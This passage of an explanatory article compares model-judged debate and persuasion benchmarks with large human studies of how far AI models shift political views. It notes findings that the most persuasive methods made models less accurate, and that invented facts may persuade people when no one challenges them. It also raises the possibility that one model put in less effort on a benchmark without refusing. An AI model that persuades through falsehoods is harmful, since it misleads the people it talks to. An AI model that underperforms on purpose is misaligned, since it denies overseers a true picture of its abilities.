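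A more serious limitation is that the judges and targets are all models. If the same kind of prose sways both, the two rankings will agree even if that prose doesn't move people. A target may also change its position because training has made it agreeable, which is weak evidence of how a sceptical person would respond.

### Whether people rank the models in the same order

Two large studies compared models by how much they changed people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. Some participants chatted with a model about either a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. A placebo group had no persuasive conversation.

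Claude models came first overall in both experiments. In August 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 led Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, the four models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In November Claude Sonnet 4.5 led newer models from OpenAI and Google, and Grok 4 came last.

However, the models' order, including which came first, depended heavily on the instructions. Chen and colleagues tested every model with a plain prompt that only asked it to persuade and an information prompt that told it to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows the November results as the percentage-point change in support for the policy in the direction the model argued.

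| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranked first with one prompt and last with the other. The standard errors for the two prompt columns are about two to five points, so several of these gaps could be chance. But GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of only about one point. A ranking of persuaders therefore partly measures how well each model suits the prompt, and this may also be true of Mazur's ranking.

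None of those seven models is in the snapshots of Mazur's tests. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which Mazur has also tested. They describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. In his newsletter *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise lists Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, ahead of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

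Claude models came out on top with people, as they did with Mazur's judges and targets. This is only limited support for his rankings, because models from one company resemble each other, so the studies aren't fully independent. The prompt may also have helped Claude. In the experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told every model to use the information-based strategy, which in the other study helped Claude and hurt OpenAI's models. With a plain prompt, a different model might have led.

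An earlier study gives another reason not to infer persuasiveness from general ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. The two versions were about the same size but differed in their later training. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The study included no Claude models, so it doesn't test Claude's lead.

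### Why a good debater might not persuade

*This House Debates AI* offers the most direct evidence that verdicts and persuasion are related. Five people rated each of its 100 debates between a Llama model and experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average score. The paper also reports that raters' own positions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or a person.

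That result concerns one person's verdict and the same person's change of mind. A rater may have named a side the winner because it had persuaded them. The result doesn't show that a panel's verdict predicts how far other readers will change their minds, and the inference is even weaker if the panel consists of models.

The 2026 Hackenburg study also tested human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. In text conversations, they moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat. Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, and people who had done well in an online persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2. The difference between the debaters and the tournament group is within the margin of error, so years of competitive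 debate gave the debaters at most a small advantage over talented amateurs.

The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, apparently because they could supply so much information. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI systems to about 50 words per message and made them reply at human speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

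This complicates the worry that model judges favour long speeches, because a judge that rewards length may correctly pick the side that would persuade more people even when the other side argued better. If length explains part of Claude's lead, Claude may be a worse debater than its rating suggests but no less persuasive.

Accuracy could make a model's rating differ from its ability to persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

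Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the listener's mind. In a private conversation, no opponent challenges invented facts, so a model that invents them freely might persuade people well but lose debates.

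Rebuttal is essential in a debate, but it may make a model less persuasive in conversation. Chen and colleagues found that participants' attitudes moved less in conversations where the model challenged them more. Each extra point for "argumentative framing", on a scale from 1 to 5, went with a third of a point less movement on a five-point attitude scale. Admitting uncertainty and tradeoffs also went with less movement, though the link was weaker. These are only correlations, and a stubborn participant gives a model more to rebut, so resistance may cause the arguing instead of the other way round.

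The studies differ on how much evidence helps. Chen and colleagues found almost no link between attitude change and a model's use of named sources and numbers, whereas the Hackenburg studies found that information was central. These measures are different, since a conversation can contain many factual claims without citing a source for any of them. The studies also used different models and issues. It is still hard to say whether the evidence that persuades a debate judge would also change a listener's mind.

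Mazur's debaters also can't respond to the judges, who only read the transcript. They adapt instead to an opponent who will never agree with them. In the 2025 Hackenburg study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Mazur's Persuasion Benchmark is closer to the conversations in these studies because the persuader can answer the target's own objections.

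Neither of Mazur's tests measures whether a change of mind lasts. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Researchers can't make a comparable measurement when the target of persuasion is a model, unless that model remembers the conversation in later ones.

### How others have read the ranking

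The debate benchmark has attracted little public discussion, but thezvi treated Opus 4.7's score as evidence about which tasks the model is willing to do well, rather than as a warning about its power to persuade. Mazur's other results complicate that reading. Opus 4.7 scored 72.8 on his Thematic Generalization Benchmark, down from 80.6 for Opus 4.6, and refusals did not cause the drop. The model may have put in less effort without refusing, or it may be worse at the task.

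The business site Startup Fortune misdescribed the side swap and took the debate score as a sign of agentic ability, the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Opus 4.7 did lead GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks, when the model was released, so a model can have both abilities. But a debater only has to write a few speeches, so its rating can't show whether it can plan a job, use software or recover from a failed step.

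Academic research on persuasion has largely developed separately from Mazur's tests. The 2026 Hackenburg study cites neither of his benchmarks in its 74 references. Its data are public, so anyone could compare its results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with Mazur's. Three models are too few to validate a ranking, but a clear reversal of their order would be a reason to doubt that his model listeners respond as people do.
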